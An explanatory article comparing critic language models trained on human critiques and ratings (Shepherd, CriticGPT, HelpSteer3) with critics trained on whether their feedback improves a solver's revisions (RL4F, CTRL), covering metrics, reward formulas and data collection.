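# Critics trained for downstream usefulness compared with critics trained on human critique labels

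## What is a critic model, and how is its usefulness measured?

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. The model that wrote the answer is the solver (papers also call it the actor, the generator or the task model). Critics have two main uses. First, a critique can help people who check a model's work notice errors they would have missed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries for this purpose, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Second, the solver can use the critique, along with the task and its first attempt, to write a revised answer. Some systems repeat this cycle of critique and revision several times.

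Critics also differ in what they learn from. A label-trained critic, such as Shepherd or CriticGPT, learns from critiques that people wrote or from people's ratings of critiques. An outcome-trained critic, such as one trained with RL4F or CTRL, is rewarded according to how good the solver's revised answer is. The two signals often agree, but they can differ even on a very small program.

### One faulty program, two critiques

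Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and the solver writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function works on 3, 8, 5. For the list −5, −2, it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because neither number is greater than the starting value of 0.

A precise critique might read: "`best` starts at 0, so a list of negative numbers gives 0. Start from `numbers[0]`." A vague one might read: "This may fail on some inputs. Rewrite it more simply and check the edge cases." The solver changes one line after the precise critique and replaces the loop with `return max(numbers)` after the vague one, and both new programs pass every test.

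A person rating the two critiques would score the precise one much higher, and training on such ratings pushes a critic towards writing critiques like it. A reward computed from the tests gives both critiques full marks. If the solver had made a mistake in the one-line edit, the vague critique would have scored higher. Over many programs, precise critiques should score higher on average, because vague ones work only when the solver can find the bug unaided. The size of the difference depends on the solver.

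Suppose the vague critique also contained a false objection, meaning a claimed fault that does not exist, such as "The loop also skips the last number." A careful rater would mark the critique down for it, but the rewritten program would still pass, so the outcome reward would not change.

### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the desired output for each example input more probable. For a critic π, the input is a task x and an answer y, the output is a critique c, and training raises log π(c | x, y). The critiques can come from different sources. Saunders and colleagues used critiques that people had written. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write the critiques, then filtered them by whether the solver's revision was correct, so revision outcomes affected the critic's training before reinforcement learning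 began.

A reward model is a separate network that takes a task, an answer and a critique as input and outputs a score. It learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new critique. Its scores replace human ratings during training, because a critic then produces far more text than anyone could read.

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques, each critique receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a reward model or from running tests on the revised answer. A common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several critiques of the same answer and compares them. The advantage of critique i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every critique in the group leads to a passing program, all the advantages are zero and the critic learns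 nothing from that example. For `largest`, the critic would therefore learn no preference between the precise and the vague critique if those two made up the group. Most systems also subtract a penalty when the critic drifts too far from the model it started as.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs and needs no reward model. Given a preferred critique c⁺ and a rejected one c⁻, it minimises

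−log σ( β [ log(π(c⁺)/π₀(c⁺)) − log(π(c⁻)/π₀(c⁻)) ] ),

where every probability is conditional on the task and the answer, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. In effect the training widens the gap between the two critiques, measured against where the model began. Training on judgments of which of two critiques is better is critique-preference training, whether the judgments feed DPO or a reward model. The judge may be a person or another language model. Papers use the word "preference" for both, so one has to look. DPO can also act on the solver instead of the critic: Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, use pairs in which the revised answer is the preferred text and the original answer the rejected one.

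### Measuring the critique itself

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) introduced CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They asked raters several separate questions because it can be hard to say which of two critiques is better. For example, one critique of a buggy program might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another misses the bug and makes two minor but true quibbles.

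One measure of a critic's usefulness is recall, the share of known errors in an answer that the critic points out. To create known errors, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Raters then read the description and marked on a seven-point scale whether a critique had caught that bug. They agreed with one another more on this question than on the others. The weakness of this measure is that a critic gets no credit for finding a real bug that nobody recorded.

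The same form includes two questions about whether a critique contains at least one fake problem and whether it contains at least one nitpick. A fake problem is a false objection, and a nitpick is a true but trivial complaint, such as that `n` is a poor variable name. Both questions are about the critique as a whole, so a critique with one invented bug can look the same in the results as one with five.

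Recall is a poor measure of a critic unless false objections are also counted, because a critic that objected to every line of a program would miss almost nothing. McAleese and colleagues found a milder version of this problem throughout their project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems.

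Many critics also judge whether the answer as a whole is right or wrong. Verdict accuracy is how often that judgment is correct. It is easy to compute wherever tests or an answer key exist, but it depends heavily on the mix of answers. If 92 out of 100 programs are faulty, a critic that labels every program "incorrect" scores 92%. A critic also gets full credit for a correct verdict based on a false reason, such as rejecting `largest` on the false grounds that its loop skips the last number.

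### Measuring the revision

For revisions the natural figure is accuracy before and after. Two quantities make up the difference. The correction rate is the share of all answers that were wrong before revision and right after it. The regression rate is the share of all answers that were right before and wrong after. The answers that are right at the end are those that were right at the start, less the ones the revision spoiled, plus the ones it repaired, and so

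accuracy after = accuracy before + correction rate − regression rate.

Take 100 invented answers, 60 of them right, and give them to two invented critics.

| | Cautious critic | Bold critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 58 | 45 |
| Right before, wrong after | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong before, right after | 12 | 25 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 28 | 15 |
| Accuracy after | 60 + 12 − 2 = 70 | 60 + 25 − 15 = 70 |

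Both critics lead to the same final accuracy, but they suit different situations. The bold critic is the better choice if there is a reliable way to identify which initial answers are wrong and use it only on those. Otherwise, the cautious critic is safer.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a solver that passed 7.88% of a set of competition programming problems at its first attempt. With critiques from CTRL, the critic they trained, the correction rate was 4.73% and the regression rate was 0.85%, which gives the reported accuracy of 11.76% (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85). With GPT-4o as the critic, the correction rate was slightly higher, at 4.85%, but the regression rate was 2.06%, so accuracy rose only to 10.67%.

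The denominator needs watching. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model hears that its answer is wrong whether or not it is. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and rescued about 6% of its wrong ones. These are shares of the initially correct and the initially wrong answers, and the 6% can't stand beside the 4.73% above, which is a share of all answers. Converting is easy enough. If the revision spoils a share s of the right answers and repairs a share f of the wrong ones,

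accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − s) + (1 − accuracy before) × f.

On the invented hundred, the chemistry model's rates would cost between 13 and 19 right answers and win back two or three.

### Why the measures disagree

A solver may correct an answer without learning what was wrong with it. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) gave language models wrong answers to school maths problems and had each model play the student who had made the mistake. The feedback addressed the student's actual misconception, addressed a different one, or only marked the answer wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 94%, 93% and 92% of the time, respectively, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 91%, 89% and 73% of the time. An outcome reward in this setting would score a wrong diagnosis nearly as high as a right one. This is an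 extreme case, though, because the models hadn't made the mistakes themselves and could probably have solved the problems without feedback.

A correct critique can also fail to improve the solver's answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write feedback using the correct answer, which the solver couldn't see, and gave the solver up to ten attempts. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers ended 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to solvers not using clear and accurate feedback, and fewer to bad feedback. They tested models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. Still, a critic that learns only from revisions gets no credit for correct objections its solver can't use.

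A controlled comparison by Kim and colleagues on writing tasks shows how much the solver matters. Given the same critique, a larger solver followed it more closely and improved its text more. When they instead used a larger critic with the same solver, a judge model rated the critiques higher, but the revisions were only slightly better on average.

Solvers also follow bad advice. On multiple-choice-style items chosen so that advice could affect the result, *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports that 27.6% of a model's correct answers became wrong after a bare note in favour of a wrong answer, and 40.2% after a note with a false rationale, compared with 5.2% with no advice. These rates depend heavily on the layout of the prompt. When the model's own earlier reasoning was replayed as its previous turn, the bare wrong note made only 1.9% of correct answers wrong, but the share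 of wrong answers that a bare correct note could fix also fell, from 80.2% to 23.3%. Two studies with identical critics could therefore report quite different correction and regression rates because only one shows the solver its earlier work.

A revision can follow a critique exactly and still fail. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over a sequence of feedback, reports revisions that satisfy every current request and in doing so break a requirement the earlier draft had met.

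### Direct refinement

A second attempt often helps even without a critique. Direct refinement means asking the solver to improve its answer given only the task and that answer. It is the baseline a critic has to beat. Without it, researchers would credit the critic with improvements the solver would have made anyway.

Kim and colleagues compared revisions made with and without critiques on a writing benchmark where the original texts averaged 72.33 points. Revision with no critique added 0.97 points, revision with a generic critique added 1.01, and revision with critiques from their trained critic added 2.78. When they shuffled the trained critic's critiques so that each text received comments meant for another, the gain fell to 0.55. So revision alone could produce about a third of the 2.78-point gain, and the rest depended on comments that fitted the text.

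Saunders and colleagues ran into a harder version of this problem in 2022. Revisions made with a critique seemed to beat direct refinement only when the researchers sampled several critiques and used the one the model itself scored as most helpful. That selection takes extra computation, and using it to sample several direct refinements and keep the best seemed to give an even stronger baseline. Their results were noisy and their models are old, but a fair comparison should still give the baseline a similar computation budget, because a critic has to generate extra text.

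Many papers leave out direct refinement. In the main results of Xi and colleagues, the "No Critic" row is the solver's accuracy before any revision. Their fine-tuned critic raises the smaller solver's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 36.90% to 44.24%, but we can't tell how much of that 7.34-point gain would have come from a second try without a critique. The omission matters less when comparing two critics, provided that both work with the same solver on the same first answers, because the gain from a second try alone is then the same for both.

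A comparison of label-trained and outcome-trained critics should establish which kind leads to better revisions, which finds more of the real errors, and which raises fewer false objections.

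## How is a critic trained on human critiques and ratings?

People can train a critic by writing critiques for it to imitate, or by rating critiques that a model has written, so that training favours the kind they rate highly. Writing critiques is harder, because an annotator must find a fault before describing it, whereas a rater only has to recognise a good description. OpenAI trained critics on human labels in 2022 and 2024, and Meta did so in 2023. Their models were far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but the way each team gathered its labels still shows what such a critic can and can't learn.

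### Imitating critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues collected their data in rounds. First, OpenAI's labelers read a passage, usually a short story, a Wikipedia article or a news page. They wrote questions that each asked for a summary of one aspect of the passage, then wrote the answers. Training on these gave a model that could summarise. Next, the labelers critiqued that model's summaries, and training on the critiques gave a model that could both summarise and critique. In the last round, the labelers judged the model's own critiques.

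In one passage, a quiet king who does all the work himself turns out to be Steve, a character from the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

Labelers had to list an answer's faults with the most serious first. Each critique had to cover a single issue and be specific, which ruled out remarks such as "This answer could be better". Labelers also graded each fault as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. The training set contained 15,277 critiques of these summaries and another 19,194 from earlier question-answering and summarisation tasks.

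The training was supervised fine-tuning, which raises log π(c | x, y). This is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the human-written critique, each given the ones before it. The model takes the passage, the question and the summary as input, but training doesn't adjust its weights to make them more probable.

This objective measures how well the critic predicts the labeler's wording, not how well it finds faults. For example, a labeler might write that the faulty program `largest` returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A critic that predicts "positive" instead of "negative" is penalized for only one word, even though its critique would be false, while a critic that would have described the bug correctly in different words is penalized for many.

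Every critique in the training data followed a "Yes" to the question of whether the answer had any faults, so the model wrote a critique when asked even if the answer was perfect. Saunders and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no prediction to decide whether to ask for one.

The researchers also trained the model on human ratings. Labelers looked at 8 to 16 model-written critiques of an answer and marked which were valid and helpful, and 41,724 of these judgments were used in training. The model learned to predict the labelers' judgments. Its helpfulness score for a critique was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers used this score to choose among finished critiques, but not as a reward for writing better ones.

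### Forum replies and paid annotations

Forums are a cheaper source of human critiques, since their users correct one another without pay. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used forum discussions to train a 7-billion-parameter critic at Meta. The discussions came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 fairly serious sections of Reddit, such as AskHistorians and AskCulinary. They treated a post's title and subtitle as the question, a top-level comment as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

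Many replies were jokes or further questions, so the team filtered them. One filter kept replies containing "wrong", "incorrect" or "beg to differ", which suggested that the answer had mistakes, and replies containing "agree" or "that's right", which suggested that the answer was mostly correct but the reply might improve it. The team also collected critiques if users edited their answers after the critiques appeared. This is similar to the signal used to train critics on outcomes, because it depends on what somebody did after reading the critique, but nobody checked that the edit made the answer better.

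The team used votes as a proxy for accuracy. For an answer with mistakes, the critique needed a score above 2 and above the answer's own score. For a mostly correct answer, the team looked for an answer score of about 10 or more and a critique with at least a little support. They then kept the highest-scoring critique from each post and dropped material with links, images or videos.

Popular forum replies can be wrong, and even correct ones can be poor models of how to write. In one training example, someone asks when Internet Explorer will support rounded corners, and the answer says that no plans exist beyond version 8. The reply correctly points out that version 9 was to support the feature, but it begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends by asking someone to kill the browser. Wang and colleagues found the forum data more informative and varied than their paid annotations, but less formal.

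Reviewers at RWS Moravia, a language-services company, wrote the paid annotations. Each reviewer saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and explained what was wrong with the candidate. The questions came mainly from ten public datasets, eight on reasoning and two on summarisation. For most of the reasoning datasets, one of two language models, LLaMA-65B or LIMA-30B, generated the candidate answers. About a third of the final examples used school maths problems.

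Reviewers sorted errors into types such as arithmetic, faulty deduction and common sense. The team later removed comments on redundancy and on consistency with the context, which they judged unhelpful, and joined the remaining comments on each answer with words such as "Firstly" and "Besides". The final 1,317 examples cost about $10,500 at the quoted $8 each. The reviewers were not necessarily specialists in the subject. The company counted them as experts, but its stated requirements were native English, strong writing skills and at least a high-school education.

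Annotators could see the correct answer, which made errors easier to find, but Shepherd has to write its critiques without it. An annotator who sees that the answer is 72 may confidently reject 70. A model that learns the confident tone but can't do the calculation will sometimes reject a right answer just as confidently. The paper doesn't test for this effect separately.

With the forum data, the full set came to about 8,000 examples. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on them in batches of 64 for up to 3,000 steps, or about 24 passes through the data, whereas Saunders and colleagues had made a single pass. The team read the feedback that each saved version of Shepherd wrote on 20 held-out examples and kept the best three versions. They then had GPT-4 choose the final version, so the selection depended partly on a language model even though the training text came from people.

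The team also tried adding 100, 600 or 1,300 examples from paid annotators to the forum data, and more examples gave a better critic. The evidence is weak because GPT-4 was again the judge and the test had only 52 questions.

### Turning ratings into a reward

McAleese and colleagues made ratings the main training signal for CriticGPT. Most ratings concerned code in which contractors had inserted a bug. For example, a contractor might take a correct version of `largest` that starts from `numbers[0]`, change the starting value to 0, and then describe the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

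To make the bugs hard to find, the researchers gave contractors a critic to run on the altered code and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, and for much of the data contractors used an early CriticGPT instead of ChatGPT.

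The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Besides answering the questions about the inserted bug, false objections and nitpicks, the contractor rated whether each critique missed other serious problems, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. When other people re-rated the contractors' descriptions, the researchers found that contractors tended to overrate their own. Contractors did occasionally acknowledge that a model had written a better critique.

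The reward model learned to predict the overall ranking. The detailed answers about bugs and false objections therefore reached the critic only so far as they swayed the contractor's overall opinion. A common loss for learning from rankings takes a preferred critique c⁺ and a rejected one c⁻ and minimises

−log σ( r(c⁺) − r(c⁻) ),

where r is the reward model's score. Training pushes the two scores apart in the right order. CriticGPT's reward model also learned from ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers, in a mix that the researchers tuned for accuracy on critiques.

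The critic then trained against this reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far one update can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated critic divided by its probability under the critic that wrote it, and let A be the advantage, meaning how much better the critique scored than expected. PPO maximises the average of

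min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

When ε is 0.2 and a token's advantage is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 doesn't increase the training objective. The critic has to write new critiques and have them scored before training can push it further in that direction. This limit matters because the reward model only estimates how people would rate a critique, and its estimates become less reliable for critiques unlike those that people rated.

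The critic was trained without a solver. Each critique was rewarded according to how highly a contractor would probably have ranked it, whether or not it would have helped a model fix the code.

### Searching for the final critique

CriticGPT, in its standard form, doesn't hand over the first critique it writes. It runs a search that McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique in their format is a series of highlights, which are passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search works as follows:

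1. The program forces the critic to open a highlight and samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. For each of those two, the program removes the ending, forces the critic to open another highlight, and samples four more continuations.
4. Selection and sampling repeat until the search has run four rounds.
5. From all the critiques of all the rounds, the search returns the one with the highest value of *reward score + length modifier × number of highlights*.

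The first round produces 4 candidates. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, which adds 8 candidates, so the total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. The paper's general formula is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1], where n is the number of continuations, k is the number of critiques kept after each round and d is the number of rounds. It also gives 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The length modifier sets how much each extra highlight adds to a critique's total score. As an invented example, suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has four highlights and a score of 0.7. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique scores higher. With 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one does. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting by default.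 Changing the modifier lets a user trade coverage against spurious claims without retraining the critic.

The search complicates comparisons with other critics, because human ratings affect the result twice, once when PPO trains the critic and again when the reward model picks among 28 drafts. If another critic writes only one draft, some of the difference in their results may come from the search's extra computation. McAleese and colleagues therefore also report several results without the search, labeled "RL only".

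### Why the contractors inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues paid people to add mistakes to ChatGPT's answers, although it already makes plenty unaided. Many ordinary answers contain no serious mistake, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. When an answer does contain one, a rater may not know about it and so can't mark down a critique for missing it. Raters also struggle to check obscure claims, and style can sway them. When they know which mistake was added, they can check whether a critique catches it.

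Agreement between raters supports this reasoning. Two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was poorly rated and came unmodified from ChatGPT's training data. Agreement improved significantly when the code had an inserted bug and the contractors had a description of it. The inserted bugs were also more severe than natural ones, which may have made the choice easier, so the description may not explain all of the improvement.

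Low agreement between raters means their labels are noisy. If two raters work independently and each picks the better critique with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Raters who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, while raters who are right 70% of the time agree on only 58%, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing. If a reward model is trained on the second group's labels, 30% of its training labels are wrong.

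The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons for unaltered code. These did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on natural ones that people had already caught. The researchers thought noisier ratings had probably produced a worse reward model, but they didn't test this. GPT-4, rather than people, scored these critics, using the same questions as the human raters. The result is also specific to the amount of computation the researchers had, and a larger collection of noisy comparisons might have narrowed the gap.

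Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The researchers compared them with natural bugs that people had caught in ChatGPT's code during ordinary rating work, and found that the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. Without the search, CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues say it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Ratings can therefore teach a critic to ignore a type of error because the contractors rarely inserted it.

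The natural set is also a biased sample of a model's errors. It contains only bugs that a person had already noticed, so it overrepresents the ones that are easy to spot. Neither set provides much evidence about natural bugs that nobody has found.

The researchers also found that contractors' edits left no obvious traces. When they trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, small models could hardly do it. They suggested that future work train models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like a model's own errors.

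### The labour behind the labels

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review code and write down its faults, so that they could compare these critiques with CriticGPT's. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they declined about 4% of tasks. The median critique took about 50 minutes. If the mean were the same, 10,000 critiques would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

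Even so, the contractors caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. After reading the human critiques, the researchers thought the main cause was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They stressed that other people could probably have beaten the models, but these contractors belonged to the pool that produced training data for ChatGPT and CriticGPT.

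Rating also needed supervision. Contractors had to explain their ratings in writing, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a random sample of each contractor's tasks (a median of 14%). Data collection lasted several months. Saunders and colleagues had used similar checks. They paid their labelers by the hour and generally gave 5% of the tasks to ten people each to see whether their rankings agreed.

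### HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger public set of human critiques, which NVIDIA built with more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. It covers 81,642 language model responses: 37,276 to general requests, 18,404 on coding, 16,126 in languages other than English and 9,836 on science and technology. Annotators for the coding and science tasks needed a relevant degree or experience in software engineering.

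Each annotator wrote 2 to 10 sentences in English about how helpful a response was. This feedback had to open with a fixed phrase that called the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Annotators could check facts on the internet but couldn't use language models. For coding tasks, they also considered whether the program had enough explanatory comments and followed good practice, so the feedback covers broader quality as well as errors.

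Three to five people reviewed each response, and the team kept the three comments whose helpfulness judgments agreed most closely. If even those three differed too much, the team dropped the example. About 250,000 comments remained.

This filter treats disagreement differently from the CriticGPT project, which gave raters a known bug to agree on. Wang and colleagues inspected early feedback and found that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. But when four people call a program perfectly helpful and a fifth objects, the fifth is sometimes the only one who ran it. Wang and colleagues also say that wide disagreement typically means somebody overlooked or misunderstood something important. A critic would be most useful on responses with easily overlooked faults, and the filter probably removes many such responses.

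The team fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of Shepherd, to imitate the comments. The resulting critic reproduced patterns in the comments, including praise. Many of its comments described a response without suggesting any improvement, and the team had to sample 16 comments to get about 4 that a second model could act on. The team found those by ranking the comments by how often words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" appeared in them.

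A separate group of annotators revised 14,461 of the responses according to the feedback. A second model learned to edit answers from these revisions. The critic learned only from the written comments and received no reward based on the revisions.

Much of the current work on HelpSteer3 uses its critiques for a different purpose. Three papers from 2026 train generative reward models, which compare two answers, explain their strengths and faults, and choose the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Alibaba) rewards explanations that resemble the human critiques. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team) turns the human critiques into checklists and rewards a model for covering the points on them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, Tsinghua University and Tencent) learns criteria from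 12,000 examples with human critiques and extends them to 48,000 that record only which answer is better. All three use the human critiques in addition to a reward for choosing the right answer.

All three projects use a language model to extract the main points from the human text or to judge whether a new explanation matches them, so that model's mistakes enter the reward. Li and colleagues and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* both cite the cost of human critiques as a reason to train a further model that can substitute for them where none exist.

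### What the labels leave out

Annotators miss some faults, so the labels omit them. When a critic learns to imitate a critique that overlooks a bug, it becomes less likely to mention similar bugs in future.

Rating a critique takes less skill than writing one. A contractor who would never have noticed that `largest` fails on negative numbers can confirm it in seconds after reading about it in a critique. Saunders and colleagues argued for training critics partly because verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A critic trained on ratings can therefore become better at finding faults than the people who rate its critiques.

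Training on human ratings can't go beyond what the raters are able to confirm. One answer in Shepherd's evaluation said that a compound called nonenal causes the body odour of old people, and a critique said the right compound is nonanal. One study points to a form of nonenal, but another failed to detect it and found more nonanal. Wang and colleagues at Meta give this as a case where rating feedback takes deep knowledge of the field. A rater without that knowledge can only guess or go by how plausible the critique sounds, and the reward model then learns to give plausible critiques high scores. Having contractors insert bugs avoids this problem for critiques of those bugs, but not for critiques of other faults.

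Labels also become outdated. Shepherd's annotators corrected the reasoning of models from 2023, and CriticGPT's contractors mostly worked on short pieces of Python. McAleese and colleagues warned that their data included no multi-file projects and didn't resemble the work they expected future agents to do. They also hadn't studied bugs that spread over many lines.

HelpSteer3 is newer but has similar gaps. Its requests come from two collections of real conversations with chatbots, one from before April 2023 and the other from before April 2024, and its responses come from models such as Mistral Large 2 and Gemma 2. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also excluded requests that called for responses of more than 2,000 words. They acknowledge that people have since begun to ask for harder things.

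A critic trained only on human critiques and ratings has to generalise from old mistakes to new ones. It may succeed when the new mistakes resemble the old ones, as off-by-one errors do across programs. If the solver rarely makes such simple mistakes and instead goes wrong in longer and subtler ways, people have to read and label its new answers, and this reading takes longer as the solver improves.

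## How is a critic trained on whether its feedback helps?

If a program or a second model can score the solver's answers, a critic can learn from the solver's newest mistakes without anyone labelling them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The critic reads a task and the solver's first answer and writes a critique.
2. The solver, whose weights stay fixed, reads the critique and revises its answer.
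3. The program or the second model scores the revision.
4. An update makes critiques that led to high scores more probable.

For a task x, a first answer y, a critique c and a revised answer y′, training looks for the critic π that maximises

J(π) = E[ R(y′) ], where c comes from π(c | x, y) and y′ comes from the solver, given x, y and c.

R is the revision's score, and E is the average over tasks, answers, critiques and revisions. To raise J, training moves the critic's weights in the average direction of

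R(y′) ∇ log π(c | x, y).

This is the same gradient as in supervised fine-tuning, except that the critic wrote the critique itself and the revision's score sets how strongly the update reinforces it. The formula contains no gradient of the solver, so the solver can be a commercial model whose weights are secret. It also has no term for whether the critique is true.

Outcome-trained critics differ mainly in where R comes from.

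### RL4F: similarity to a reference answer

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a solver more than 200 times its size. They chose a large solver because earlier work suggested that models with fewer than about 50 billion parameters couldn't act on a critique. That limit no longer holds, since the main solver of Kim and colleagues has 8 billion parameters.

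The critic first learned by imitation. For summaries, it imitated human critiques collected by Saunders and colleagues. For plans of everyday tasks, such as riding a bus, it had only 253 training examples. For sorting words alphabetically, a program introduced errors into correctly sorted lists and wrote a critique of each, such as "The word mug is missing." Imitation prepared the critic for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce critiques that the critic already writes occasionally. Imitation alone wasn't enough for sorting, where GPT-3's real mistakes differed from the artificial ones and the critic made GPT-3's answers worse.

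The critic then trained with PPO. It wrote a critique, GPT-3 revised its answer, and the reward measured how close the revision came to a reference answer. For sorting, the reward was

1 − (number of word edits needed to reach the correct list) / (length of the longer list).

If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision leaves out "mug", one edit is needed and the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

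For plans and summaries, the reward was the mean of three ROUGE scores, which measure how much the revision and the reference overlap in single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Suppose the reference says "he was betrayed by his friend Bill" and the revision says "father" instead of "friend". Six of the seven words match, four of the six pairs match, and the longest shared sequence has six words. The scores are 0.86, 0.67 and 0.86, so the reward is about 0.79, and a critique that leads to the word being corrected raises it to 1. In a 100-word summary that otherwise matched the reference, the same correction would add little more than 0.01. A correct summary in different words could score lower than a false one that copied the reference's phrasing. Akyürek and colleagues chose ROUGE because it's fast to compute, and PPO needs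 a score for every critique.

### CTRL: passing the tests

Xie and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by training CTRL on programming tasks with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. R is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and the solver both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and training updated only the critic.

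An untrained critic rarely writes a critique that leads to a passing program, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reinforce. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on critiques that the model had written with help from the tests. They ran each first program and turned the result into a hint:

| Test result | Hint for the critic |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | The program is correct; give short, positive feedback |
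| Fails every test | The program is entirely wrong; ask for a fresh start |
| Passes some tests | The input, expected output and actual output of a failed test |
| Crashes | The code that crashed and the error message |

For the faulty program `largest`, the hint would give −5, −2 as the input, −2 as the expected output and 0 as the actual output. The model could then explain the bug by working back from the wrong output.

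Critiques based on the test results helped the solver more than the raw results did. On a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 7.88% to 8.97% with the raw results and to 11.76% with the critiques. The team instructed the model not to mention the hint and deleted critiques that did. They then fine-tuned the critic on the remaining critiques with the hints removed, so it had to learn to find from the code alone what the tests had revealed.

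Like Shepherd, whose annotators could see the correct answer, the critic may learn to sound more confident than it should. After fine-tuning, CTRL's critic gave more accurate verdicts, but its feedback also led the solver to abandon correct programs more often than the untrained critic's feedback had.

In the second stage, the critic wrote critiques without hints, and the solver used them to revise its programs. Each critique contained an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict on the program, but the reward depended only on how the revised program did on the tests. The tests are needed only during training, because the finished critic works from the task and the program.

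Tests can also be incomplete. If no test of `largest` included a list of negative numbers, the faulty program would pass, and so would almost any revision of it. A critic that spotted the bug would get no more reward than one that praised the code.

### Comparing critiques within a group

The reward is noisy because the solver's output is partly random, so the same critique can lead to a passing program on one attempt and a failing one on the next. Suppose the solver succeeds 60% of the time after critique A and 40% of the time after critique B. If it revises once after each, A scores higher 36% of the time, B scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. A critique may also be several hundred words long, and a single reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show which sentence helped.

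PPO normally deals with noise by training a second network, called a value network, to predict the score. The critique's advantage then depends on how far its actual score is above or below the prediction. Xie and colleagues tried this and found the predictions were unstable. They thought a critique's quality was hard to predict because it depends on the whole text, including how accurate, complete and constructive it is.

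They switched to GRPO, which uses the average score of several critiques of the same program instead of a prediction. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one program and the revisions score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are:

- critiques 1 and 4: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- critiques 2 and 3: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

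The update makes every word of critiques 1 and 4 more probable, including any false claims, and every word of critiques 2 and 3 less probable, including any true ones. If only the first revision had passed, critique 1 would have had an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect.

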